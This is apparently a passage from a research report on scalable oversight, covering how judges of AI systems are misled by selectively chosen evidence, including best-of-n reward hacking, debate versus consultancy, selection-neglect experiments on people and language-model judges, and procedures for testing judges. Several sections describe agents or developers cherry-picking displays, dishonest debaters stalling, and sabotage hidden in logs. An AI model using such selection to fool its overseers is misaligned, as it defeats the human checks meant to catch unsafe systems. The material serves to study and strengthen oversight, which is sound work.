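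This is a form of the *winner's curse*, in which the highest of many estimates tends to be an overestimate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses it for *best-of-n* selection, where a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper lists four ways true quality can respond to stronger selection: it can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. It also states that there can be at most one turning point, which seems too strong, because two are possible if true quality rises, falls and rises again as the score goes up.

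An imperfect judge need not cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so stronger selection does no harm. Whether selection does harm depends on whether the errors favour the items that a selector would pick.

The same divergence appears in robot control. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a controller that proposes several movements and uses a simulator to choose among them. They deliberately introduced errors into the simulator. In a task with a frying pan, raising the number of proposals from 5 to 75 increased the chosen movement's predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while its true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

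Over all 60 test cases, though, more proposals helped slightly. The robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely with one proposal and 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator and 75 proposals, it completed 49.8% safely. Most of the harm was in particular groups of tasks. In one group, where the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75. An average over many kinds of case can therefore hide a serious failure in one of them.

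Limiting selection pressure is another possible remedy, but only for someone who controls the selector, and the evidence for it is mixed. Carey notes that a quantilizer has a better guarantee than other strategies only if the score tends to overestimate performance and the options it draws on are already decent. In Carey's three tests (a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game), quantilizers did better than full optimisers, which exploited the flawed score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only with the hopping robot.

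### What the opponent adds

Against the frozen judge, debate holds up much better than consultancy, with selection accuracy 4.8 to 22.9 points higher at full strength, depending on the dataset. Compared with the ensemble, debate's accuracy at full strength ranges from 4.0 points lower to 1.8 points higher. Even at the most favourable level of pressure, with the two agents equally strong, debate beats the ensemble by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the datasets.

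The researchers conclude that the opponent acts mainly as a *regulariser*, which stops an optimiser from exploiting quirks in its target. A misleading mask often depends on an unusual combination of four cells. When an opponent picks two of the four, the first agent can't complete that combination, so it has to name a class that holds up against many different replies. In most of these images that class is the true one, as it is for the ensemble.

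The numbers fit this account. If the opponent were revealing facts the judge could not otherwise use, debate should come much closer to the helpful selector, which far outperforms the ensemble on most of the datasets. Debate also lost its clear lead over consultancy when the researchers retrained the judge on selected evidence. The result is still useful to someone who has a frozen judge and cannot sample at random, because an opponent then provides much of the protection that averaging would.

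Adding an opponent also has a drawback, because half of the revealed cells then come from an agent whose only aim is to lower the judge's score for the named class. A stronger opponent made the first agent's answer more trustworthy, but it made the revealed cells harder for the judge to read. On four of the six datasets, the best judge accuracy under consultancy was higher than the best under debate with equally strong agents. Ranking the protocols by the judge's accuracy can therefore give a different order from ranking them by whether the agent's answer was right.

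### A procedure for testing a judge

The test needs cases with known answers and access to each case's full evidence pool. It starts with a judge trained on random evidence, then compares the selector with several baselines, always showing the judge the same number of items.

| What the judge sees | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| One random sample | Whether the selector is a better source of evidence than chance |
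| Many random samples in turn, with the verdicts averaged | Whether the overseer would do better without the selector |
| Evidence from a selector who knows the right answer and wants the judge to reach it | How much of the error comes from the selector's aim, and how much from the limit on what the judge can see |
| Evidence from a selector assigned to a wrong answer | How often an interested party can win with a false case |
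| The whole pool, using a stronger judge if necessary | The best result that the evidence allows |

The assigned selector matters because the consultant in the 2026 study could name any class, and the true class was often the easiest to convince the judge of. A developer who wants a verdict of "safe" can argue only for that verdict, so the relevant figure is how many unsafe systems the judge passes.

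*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong way to evaluate oversight protocols. It proposes the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better an agent scores by being truthful than by being deceptive. To calculate it here, a tester would find the best display for the right answer and the best display for any wrong one, and subtract the judge's score for the second from its score for the first. A negative result means an agent trained against this judge would learn to lie in that case. With the frozen image judges, this happens about 10% of the time on MNIST and 49% on whitened FashionMNIST, according to the consultancy figures. Those figures apply because the full-strength consultant names a wrong class exactly when some wrong class has the better display.

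**Varying the selection pressure.** Exhaustive search is impossible for most evidence pools, but best-of-n works on any of them. The tester draws n random displays of the right size, has the judge score each for the verdict the selector wants, and shows the highest-scoring one. The evidence is random when n = 1, and the best of 99 displays is on average at the cutoff for the top 1% of all possible displays. Increasing n by a factor of ten each time covers a wide range with few settings.

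Saving the displays and reusing them also helps. In one of their analyses, Khattar and colleagues stored 75 proposals for each decision and then applied the selection rule to the first few, the first ten and so on, so that every level of pressure used the same set of proposals. Another option is *soft best-of-n*, which Khalaf and colleagues also study. It chooses among the n displays at random, but displays with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. How much more likely they are sets the pressure.

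Two levels of selection pressure are too few to measure its effect on the judge. On CIFAR10, the judge's accuracy rises from 39.30% with no selection to 44.35% at an intermediate strength, then falls to 40.86% at full strength. Measuring only the two endpoints would make selection appear to have almost no effect.

**Recording confidence.** If only accuracy is recorded, a misled judge can look like one that is merely unsure. The judge in the safety-check example sees five results and gives whichever verdict is more probable. On five random results, it is right 79% of the time, and its average confidence is also 79%. If the developer shows it the best five of ten, its accuracy drops to 53%, little better than guessing, but its average confidence rises to 86%. An overseer who used confidence to decide which cases to recheck would recheck fewer of them, even though more of the verdicts were wrong.

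At each level of pressure, the tester should record accuracy, average confidence, and the share of verdicts that are both confident and wrong. Wahi recommends reporting the score and the true performance separately, and subtracting any gap that existed between them before optimisation. For a judge, this means first measuring overconfidence on random evidence. If a judge is overconfident by 5 points on random samples and by 30 on selected ones, selection accounts for 25 of the 30.

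A tester can also check a verdict without knowing the correct label, by adding more true items from the pool to the display and seeing whether the verdict changes. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, did this with MNIST digits. They trained agents to pick a small set of pixels that would settle the judge's decision, and rewarded later agents for overturning that decision with extra pixels. The judge identified 98.6% of single digits correctly from an average of 35 pixels.

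They then searched for up to 32 further pixels that would change the judge's decision the most. A display passed if the search failed to shift the decision substantially and the decision matched the one on the full image. Only 40.7% passed, so most of the verdicts depended heavily on omissions, which could not be seen from the high accuracy. Training with tougher challenges and a stricter standard raised the share to 90.6%, but the displays grew from 31 pixels to 72.

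A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since the search may have missed the pixels that would have changed the verdict. The result also depends on the judge. Hudson and colleagues compared judges with and without training against misleading extra pixels, on smaller versions of the images. Both kinds of judge chose the right digit from the displays about 95% of the time, but 78% of the displays passed a similar search with that training and 34% without it.

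### What small images can't show

Random evidence is unusually informative in these images. A digit or a shirt fills much of the frame, so four random cells nearly always include part of it. One random mask gives the right class between 31% and 67% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Averaging over masks removes much of the remaining error, which makes the ensemble a strong baseline. The researchers point out that random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it, and that an average over many such samples might favour the wrong answer.

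Oversight of AI agents can be closer to the book example than to the digit. Suppose that one line in a log of a million shows sabotage. A random sample of 100 lines has a 0.01% chance of including it. Even a thousand such samples would include it only about 10% of the time, and the one verdict based on it would then have almost no effect on the average. The ensemble would be confidently wrong, so someone has to search for the line. An opponent who knew where it was could do far more than act as a regulariser. The study's finding that debate adds little to averaging therefore may not hold when the important evidence is rare.

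The image experiments also make the selector's task easier in some ways than it would be in practice. The agents could query the frozen judge without limit and, in the 2026 study, search every possible display, whereas a developer who submits results to an outside reviewer usually gets few attempts. The judges also could not ask for a particular cell, and their input had the same form whether chance or a consultant had chosen the cells, so they had no way to account for the selection. An experimenter can at least tell a person or a language model who chose the evidence and why.

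## Testing human and language-model judges for selection neglect

Unlike the frozen image judges, people and language models can correct for selection when told about it. In experiments, people correct for it too little. Language models have not been tested in quite the same way, but several 2026 experiments found related failures. In one, judges could recognise a conflict in the evidence but still gave a one-sided verdict.

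### People shown selected evidence

In the simplest case, a sender has one fact and can reveal it or stay silent. Unravelling should leave nothing hidden. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran this game in a laboratory. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate.

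Extra information does not always make receivers more careful. In the experiment in *When Public Signals Backfire*, receivers also saw a public signal correlated with the sender's private information. When the sender stayed silent, receivers moved their guesses towards the public signal, and senders disclosed less when that signal was favourable. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without it. A reviewer who has seen a good public benchmark score may likewise worry less about a missing safety test.

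*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) varied how much evidence a sender could choose from. The sender could show at most one item in some versions of the game and at most three in others, and the pool held either that same number of items, 10 or 50. Receivers knew both the limit and the pool size. They correctly became more sceptical as the pool grew, but their guesses were still too high in all six versions.

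Receivers did comparatively well with unselected evidence. They made larger mistakes when the sender had hidden items or picked the best ones, and the mistakes were about the same size in both cases. Picking caused more error overall because it was far more common. Farina and colleagues conclude that forcing senders to fill all available slots would achieve little when the pool is large, because senders with plenty of good items already fill every slot.

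Contrary to the theory's prediction, a minority of senders consistently held back their most favourable items when the truth was unfavourable, apparently because they did not want to deceive anyone. A test that uses human volunteers as selectors may therefore underestimate how much a determined selector could mislead a judge.

### Why people neglect what they can't see

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) designed an experiment to find out why people correct too little for selection. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining numbers on the side of that guess, plus numbers from the other side if needed to bring the total revealed to three. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules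 before starting.

In one task, participants saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two others stayed hidden. Anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100, which put their average at 70. The best estimate was therefore (520 + 2 × 70) / 6 = 110, whereas the four visible numbers average 130. The mean answer was 119. A control group saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their mean answer was 110.

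Enke summarises each answer with a neglect score:

neglect = (answer − best estimate) / (average of visible numbers − best estimate)

The score is 0 for a participant who corrects fully and 1 for one who ignores the hidden numbers. Over all eight tasks, selection raised the average score by 0.4 to 0.6. Among the 53% of participants who followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully or did not correct at all. A tester should therefore look at individual judges as well as the average, because a panel can average 0.5 even if none of its judges corrects halfway.

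Most participants could do the arithmetic. In a follow-up question, almost 80% correctly gave the average of numbers known to be above or below 100. They did not seem to think of the hidden numbers. Another version of the experiment hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see.

Enke then tried several ways to reduce the neglect:

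- **Feedback.** Participants did six practice tasks and learned the true average and their earnings after every two. Their neglect did not fall.
- **A hint.** One sentence told participants to pay attention to the numbers they had not been shown as well. Mean neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.
- **Simpler problems.** Using rounder numbers, or two draws instead of six, reduced neglect by 0.2 to 0.3, even though the hidden numbers were just as easy to infer. People with less arithmetic to do had more attention left for what was missing.

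Feedback seems to have worked better in the game that Jin and colleagues studied, possibly because receivers there have only one kind of silence to learn about. In Enke's tasks, an answer could be wrong because of bad luck or because the person ignored the hidden numbers, and the feedback did not show which.

A capable selector may make selection neglect worse. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found that people in an investment game who learned from others' outcomes showed more severe neglect when those others were more sophisticated.

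### Language models given an incomplete record

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether language-model judges notice gaps in a record. The test used internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. Each judge reviewed an answer that cited a standard and had to say whether that standard was still in force on a given date. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, but no sentence saying that the newer one replaced the older. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements.

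The researchers deleted 24 of 48 real replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The table shows how many of these errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges gave the record far more weight than it deserved. The record always listed a current document as "in force", but it also listed a replaced document that way half the time, so the line had a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of the document being current. The judges did not know how many entries were missing, but several in effect treated the record as complete. Changing the line to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help.

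When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the judges again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, though Shah and colleagues found the effect statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Labelling the line as an unverified note had a similar effect. Gemma again caught at most 5 of the 13 errors it had stopped catching.

The judges also went back to wrongly objecting to standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Each of these standards had nearly the same title as the newer document. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the texts again, with the same strengths and weaknesses as before, but it did not teach them how much the record was worth as evidence.

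### When absence is evidence

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to draw any conclusion from a missing item. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), a missing item justifies the answer "no" only when the evidence is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the list shown contains no such paper. If the list is the full index for the conference, the answer is no. If it is only the top 20 search results, or the full index of the main track alone, the answer is unknown.

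To isolate this judgement, the researchers built 2,500 pairs of test items. The two items in a pair had the same question and the same facts, but only one had evidence that covered the question. A model that always answered "unknown" would get half the items right but no complete pair.

Models from three families often answered "no" when the evidence did not justify it. They usually recognised a complete source even when it wasn't explicitly described as complete, but they also tended to treat partial sources as complete. Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. When Min and colleagues asked models to write down what the question covered and what the evidence covered, the mistakes most often began in the description of the evidence.

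This means that an oversight judge can infer "no failures" from "no failures among the results shown" only if it knows that it has every result. A developer who says "here are our test results" has not said whether those are all the results, and the models in this experiment would often have made the assumption that favoured the developer.

### Recognising a problem without acting on it

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, examined judges that were given all the evidence. They had to say whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models voted "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

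The panel gave one-sided verdicts on 18.7% of the 150 claims that a fact-checking benchmark labels as conflicting, and four individual judges did so on between 21.3% and 48.0% of them. They did this even though the instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, gave three examples and told the judges not to choose a side in such cases. Nobody has independently checked the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

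Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges whose answers passed validity checks said yes on about two-thirds of the claims where they had wrongly taken a side. They said yes on less than 12% of the claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, so they were not just agreeing with the question. A tester therefore has to measure a judge's verdicts to establish that it allows for selection, because a judge that can explain selection bias, or even point it out in a particular display, may still fail to allow for it.

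Older models also showed a gap between confidence and accuracy when evidence was missing. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) removed about half the sentences from the worked solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 95% with the full solutions to 67%, but its average confidence fell only from nearly 100% to 96%.

### Why validation on ordinary cases doesn't carry over

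Builders often validate a judge by checking how well its scores agree with reference scores over many cases. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that this can mislead. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random selection. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time.

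Most of the agreement was about which prompts tended to have good answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences within prompts therefore contributed √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge with no ability to rank answers to the same prompt could still have reached a correlation of about 0.41.

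Part of the problem was that the question asked for a score. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs it compared were tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking which was better raised the share of the gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. Landesberg cautions that the benefit was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

Selected evidence poses a harder version of this problem. The candidate answers differed in quality, but every display a developer could show comes from the same system. Any difference between the judge's scores for those displays is therefore error, and the developer will look for the display with the largest error in the system's favour. A validation set with one random display per system can't show how large that error might be.

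Suppose the quality of systems is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus a normally distributed error that depends on the display and has a standard deviation of 0.5. On random displays, the score has a correlation of 0.89 with quality. If every developer instead draws 100 random displays and shows the one that scores highest, scores rise by an average of 2.51 × 0.5, or about 1.25. A system at the 10th percentile of quality then gets roughly the score that an average system got on a random display.

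The correlation rises to 0.98 because the highest of 100 errors varies less than a single error. A builder who checked only the correlation would think the judge had improved, even though a pass mark set on random displays would now let through many bad systems.

### A three-condition test

To test directly for selection neglect, a tester can show a judge the same items with different accounts of where they came from. One version uses the safety-check example, for which the correct answers are known. The tester gives the judge the example's prior odds and pass rates, says that the checks are independent, shows five passes, and asks how likely the system is to be safe.

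| Condition | What the judge reads about the five passes | Correct probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The developer ran ten checks, and the tester drew these five at random | 88% |
| Selected, no notice | These are five results from the developer's checks | Depends on what the judge assumes |
| Selected, with notice | The developer ran ten checks, wants approval, and chose the best five to show | 55% |

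When a judge isn't told how the evidence was chosen, the right answer depends on how likely it thinks selection is. A judge that thought a random draw and the best five of ten equally likely should say 64%. It is more useful to compare the judge's answer with the one it gives in the random condition. If the two match, the judge assumes by default that evidence is random. If its answer then falls sharply when it is told about the selection, telling judges is an easy partial remedy.

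To compare the judge's correction with the Bayesian one, the tester can convert probabilities to *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, evidence with a given likelihood ratio always moves a belief by the same amount. The five passes should add 2.03 to the log odds if they are random and 0.18 if they are the best five of ten, so notice of the selection should lower the judge's answer by 1.85. A neglect score like Enke's is then

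neglect = 1 − (log odds in the random condition − log odds with notice) / 1.85

For example, a judge that answers 85% in the random condition and 75% with notice has lowered its log odds by 0.64, which gives a neglect score of 0.66. A negative score means that the judge overcorrected. Because the formula uses the judge's own answer in the random condition, being consistently too confident or too cautious isn't counted as selection neglect.

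**Checking that the judge responds to the numbers.** A judge might lower its confidence by a fixed amount whenever it reads that someone chose the evidence. To detect this, the tester should vary the pool size in the notice condition. The correct answer falls from 79% for a pool of six to 50% for a pool of twenty. A pool of five is particularly useful because the developer has hidden nothing, so the answer should stay at 88%. Any drop is a false alarm of the kind the warning brought back in the record-gap study.

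Showing the judge four passes and one failure makes the test more demanding. If the five results were chosen at random, the probability of safety is 56%. If they are the best five of ten, the visible failure means that the other five checks also failed, and the probability is about 0.1%. A judge that lowers its confidence only slightly to account for selection will be badly wrong.

To find out why a judge neglects selection, the tester can add a hint about the hidden results, as Enke did, or ask in a separate conversation how many failures the developer probably left out. If the hint helps, the judge probably wasn't thinking about the hidden results. If the judge describes the selection correctly but keeps its old verdict, it has the problem Xu found, and more explanation may not fix it.

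A language model might do well on this test by recognising a textbook probability problem, but still neglect selection when it reads a long agent log. So the tester should also use realistic evidence, for which no formula gives the correct answer. The tester can then compare the judge's answers with how often the systems behind a given kind of display turn out to be safe. About 400 labelled displays per condition are enough to measure that frequency to within 5 percentage points.

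The realistic version needs separate cases for each condition, even if the displays look identical. Among systems for which a random draw produced five passes, 88% are safe, and relabelling their displays as selected would not change that. A judge that correctly lowered its answer to 55% would then look wrong. The tester therefore has to run the actual selector on a fresh set of systems and use the matching displays it produces.

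Much of this test has already been run on people. Farina and colleagues varied the pool size, and they cite two earlier experiments, by Brown and Fragiadakis (2019) and Degan and colleagues (2023), that compared strategically selected evidence with random evidence. None of the language-model studies described here has run the three conditions. Shah and colleagues removed entries at random, with no interested party, and did not state how many were missing. Min and colleagues varied whether the evidence was complete, but scored answers as right or wrong instead of measuring shifts in belief. Xu's judges saw all the evidence, and Landesberg's chose between answers rather than between displays of evidence about the same system.

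These studies therefore don't show how much a current model lowers its confidence when told that a developer picked the best five of ten results, or whether it lowers its confidence more for the best five of twenty. The record-gap test also needs repeating, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 now have successors.

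## Setting two interested parties against each other

Adding an opponent protected the frozen image judges about as well as averaging over random samples did. Economists had reached a similar result for juries decades earlier. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a civil trial in which both sides pay to produce statistical evidence and show the jury only some of it. The jury is a naive judge and is biased before the trial starts, but it still reaches the verdict that full information would support, provided both sides choose to produce evidence.

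### How a naive jury gets the right answer

In *Strategic behavior at trial*, Botelho (2001) explains the model with a coin. The chance of heads, p, stands for how liable the defendant actually is. Both sides know p and pay the same price per flip. The plaintiff shows only heads and the defendant shows only tails. The jury treats every flip it sees as random and adds it to its bias, which works like flips it saw before the trial.

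Suppose p is 0.2, a flip costs $1, and the award is $500 times the jury's estimate of p. The jury starts as if it had already seen six heads and four tails, so its initial estimate is 0.6. If we ignore luck in the flips, each side's best choice is as follows.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's bias | 6 | 4 |
| Plaintiff makes 50 flips and shows the heads | 10 | 0 |
| Defendant makes 75 flips and shows the tails | 0 | 60 |
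| What the jury counts | 16 | 64 |

The jury's estimate is 16/80, or 0.2, which is correct. The bias disappears because favourable evidence costs more when it is rarer. A head takes five flips on average and so costs the plaintiff $5, while a tail costs the defendant $1.25. At 16 heads and 64 tails, one more head would add about $5 to the award and one more tail would take off about $1.25, so neither side gains by paying for more flips.

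The same calculation gives a formula for any case in which both sides show something:

jury's odds of heads = true odds of heads × (defendant's cost per flip / plaintiff's cost per flip)

If each flip cost the defendant 50 cents, the jury's odds would be 1 to 8 instead of 1 to 4, and its estimate would fall to 0.11. The side with cheaper evidence therefore wins more than it should.

The kind of bias matters too. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, confirm that the original bias vanishes when both sides produce evidence, but find that a strong bias worsens the quality of the cases the parties bring and defend. They also find that a second kind of bias, in how the jury weighs evidence, generally does affect the outcome. If the jury in the coin example counted every head twice, its odds would settle at 1 to 2, because the defendant would find it too expensive to correct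 them. An AI judge that gives a critic's evidence less weight than a developer's has this second kind of bias.

The argument doesn't depend on costs. Botelho credits Milgrom and Roberts (1986) with showing that competition between sufficiently opposed parties can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the verdict they would reach with full information. Whenever the verdict is wrong, one party would gain by showing the judge the missing evidence. This requires that the party has the evidence and that the judge has room to consider it.

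### Exposure that expires

Cao and Sun study an institution that can't force anyone to disclose evidence but can decide how much exposure each side gets. In their example, two advocates control separate pools of observations from the same source. Each observation has a 1/5 chance of being 9 and a 4/5 chance of being 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high verdict and the other a low one. The judge averages the observations it is shown.

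If the advocates show equal numbers of their favourites, the average is 6.5, and nines make up half the record even though they are only a fifth of the evidence.

Cao and Sun's alternative gives every observation its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds that observation. With 100 observations on each side, the high advocate shows about 20 nines and leaves 80 slots empty, while the low advocate shows about 80 fours. The observations shown average 5, which is correct because the low advocate fills about four times as many slots as the high advocate.

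The verdict settles where the two sides pull on it equally hard. At a verdict of c, each nine pulls up by 9 − c and each four pulls down by c − 4. With half the exposure on each side, the balance is

1/2 × 1/5 × (9 − c) = 1/2 × 4/5 × (c − 4)

and the solution is c = 5. Neither advocate can do better, because an observation raises an average only if it lies above it. The high advocate therefore shows everything above c, and the low advocate everything below. The distribution needn't be symmetric, since deviations above a mean always balance deviations below it. The split of exposure does matter, however. If the high advocate had two-thirds of it, the verdict would be 5.67.

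The result no longer holds if an advocate can transfer unused exposure to other items. The high advocate then fills its half with nines, the low advocate fills its half with fours, and the verdict returns to 6.5. It would be 6.5 even if nines made up four-fifths of the evidence and the true average were 8, so the judge learns nothing about the truth. Page limits and debates with a fixed number of turns per side work this way, because each party can fill its whole allotment with its best material.

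Even expiring slots lose some precision. Cao and Sun show that, for large, equal pools from the same source, selection increases the variance of the verdict by an amount that depends on how much the observations' distances from the truth vary. In the example, nines are 4 away from the truth and fours are 1 away, which raises the variance by 36%. A selected record from 200 observations is then about as precise as 147 observations shown in full.

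### Debates with a limited number of turns

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a game between two debaters who know every feature of the world. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, and then they take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time, up to N each. The judge updates correctly on the values it sees but ignores that the debaters chose them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

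Debate is guaranteed to find the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. The guarantee fails if the answer depends on even one more feature.

For example, suppose a system counts as safe only if it passes all ten checks, and the judge gives each check a 50% chance of passing. If the system does pass all ten, a debater with ten turns can show every pass and make the judge certain. With five turns, the honest debater shows five passes while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts, and the judge puts the chance of safety at 1/32, or 3%. If the system had failed a check, the honest debater could have proved it unsafe in one turn. Short debates therefore suit claims that a single counterexample can refute.

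A judge who allowed for selection would do much better here, because an opponent who had five chances to show a failed check and showed none probably has none.

Kovařík and Carey describe other ways a debate can go wrong. If the answer depends on whether the number of passes is odd or even, the judge stays at 50% until someone reveals the last check. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising unlikely problems, each of which the honest debater must use a turn to explain away. If swapping the order of the speakers changes their payoffs a lot, which is easy to test, the debate is probably far from the truth.

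Debate is easier to analyse when each item is independent evidence about the answer, because the items' log odds then add up. Each debater shows its strongest items, and the judge's error is the difference between the total log odds of the items that each side had no room to show.

The safety checks used throughout this report are evidence of this kind. Suppose a system passed eight checks out of ten. The developer shows five passes, and an opponent with access to the same records shows both failures. A naive judge then puts the probability of safety at 32%, but would put it at 62% after seeing all ten results. The estimate is lower because the developer had no room to show the other three passes.

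The table shows how often a judge gives the right verdict across many such systems, half of which are safe. The informed judge knows that the developer ran ten checks and knows how each party chooses what to show.

| What the judge sees | Naive judge | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's best five results | 53% | 58% |
| Five random results | 79% | 79% |
| Up to three passes from the developer and two failures from an opponent | 67% | 84% |
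| Up to five passes from the developer and five failures from an opponent | 84% | 88% |
| All ten results | 88% | 88% |

When only five results can be shown, an opponent makes the naive judge more accurate than the developer alone does, but less accurate than a random sample does. The informed judge does better with the opponent than with the random sample. The naive judge goes wrong because a single failure outweighs three passes. About two-thirds of safe systems fail at least one of their ten checks, and an opponent who searches all ten results will find that failure.

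### Debates in language

In the best-known early language experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and they chose what to bring to the judge's attention. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) both found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Human judges in the second study answered correctly up to 88% of the time.

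The advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, and Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains when they extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take these results as a sign that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking answers better.

In the Covid-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics judged claims about it. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, with sources. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, the share fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

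That small change combines a large gain and a large loss. The paper's breakdown implies that a correct adviser raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and that an incorrect one lowered it from 61% to 37%. If people kept responding in the same way, a single adviser would need to be right about 70% of the time to match debate. An overseer who doesn't know how often the adviser is right can't tell which protocol is better.

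The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which judges heard only one adviser. Lower scores are better. A judge who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Confirmation bias limited how well either protocol worked. When an incorrect adviser supported a judge's existing mistake, only 19% of judges ended up with the right answer. But judges did sometimes change their minds, and 51% of those who were right switched to the wrong answer when an incorrect adviser argued against them.

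Debate helped mainly by protecting correct beliefs. Among judges who started out confident and right, 13% changed to a wrong answer after debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. Among those who started out confident and wrong, 33% changed to the right answer after debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding an opponent may therefore do little to correct a judge who is already sure of the wrong answer.

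Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's answer to it. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer. In debate, a critic could also agree or disagree with the answer and give reasons. Since the judge could already see the whole answer, the critic helped by pointing out which parts deserved a closer look.

They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, although one of those gains halved under a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers.

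Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For a builder who needs one verdict per case, a single independent critique can replace a full debate and requires fewer messages.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program wrongly rejected s only when it was smaller than n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible because the smallest total is 5, the judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

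In the failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks with a special rule for n = 0 that the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

In the successful pairings, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are easy to test on a small set of labelled cases before anyone relies on a critic.

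A judge can become easier to mislead when it is allowed to check a few facts. In debates about invented countries, a Llama 3.3 70B judge that couldn't see the countries' descriptions sided with the dishonest debater 1.9% of the time. This rose to 9.4% when the judge could ask two yes-or-no questions of a model that had the description.

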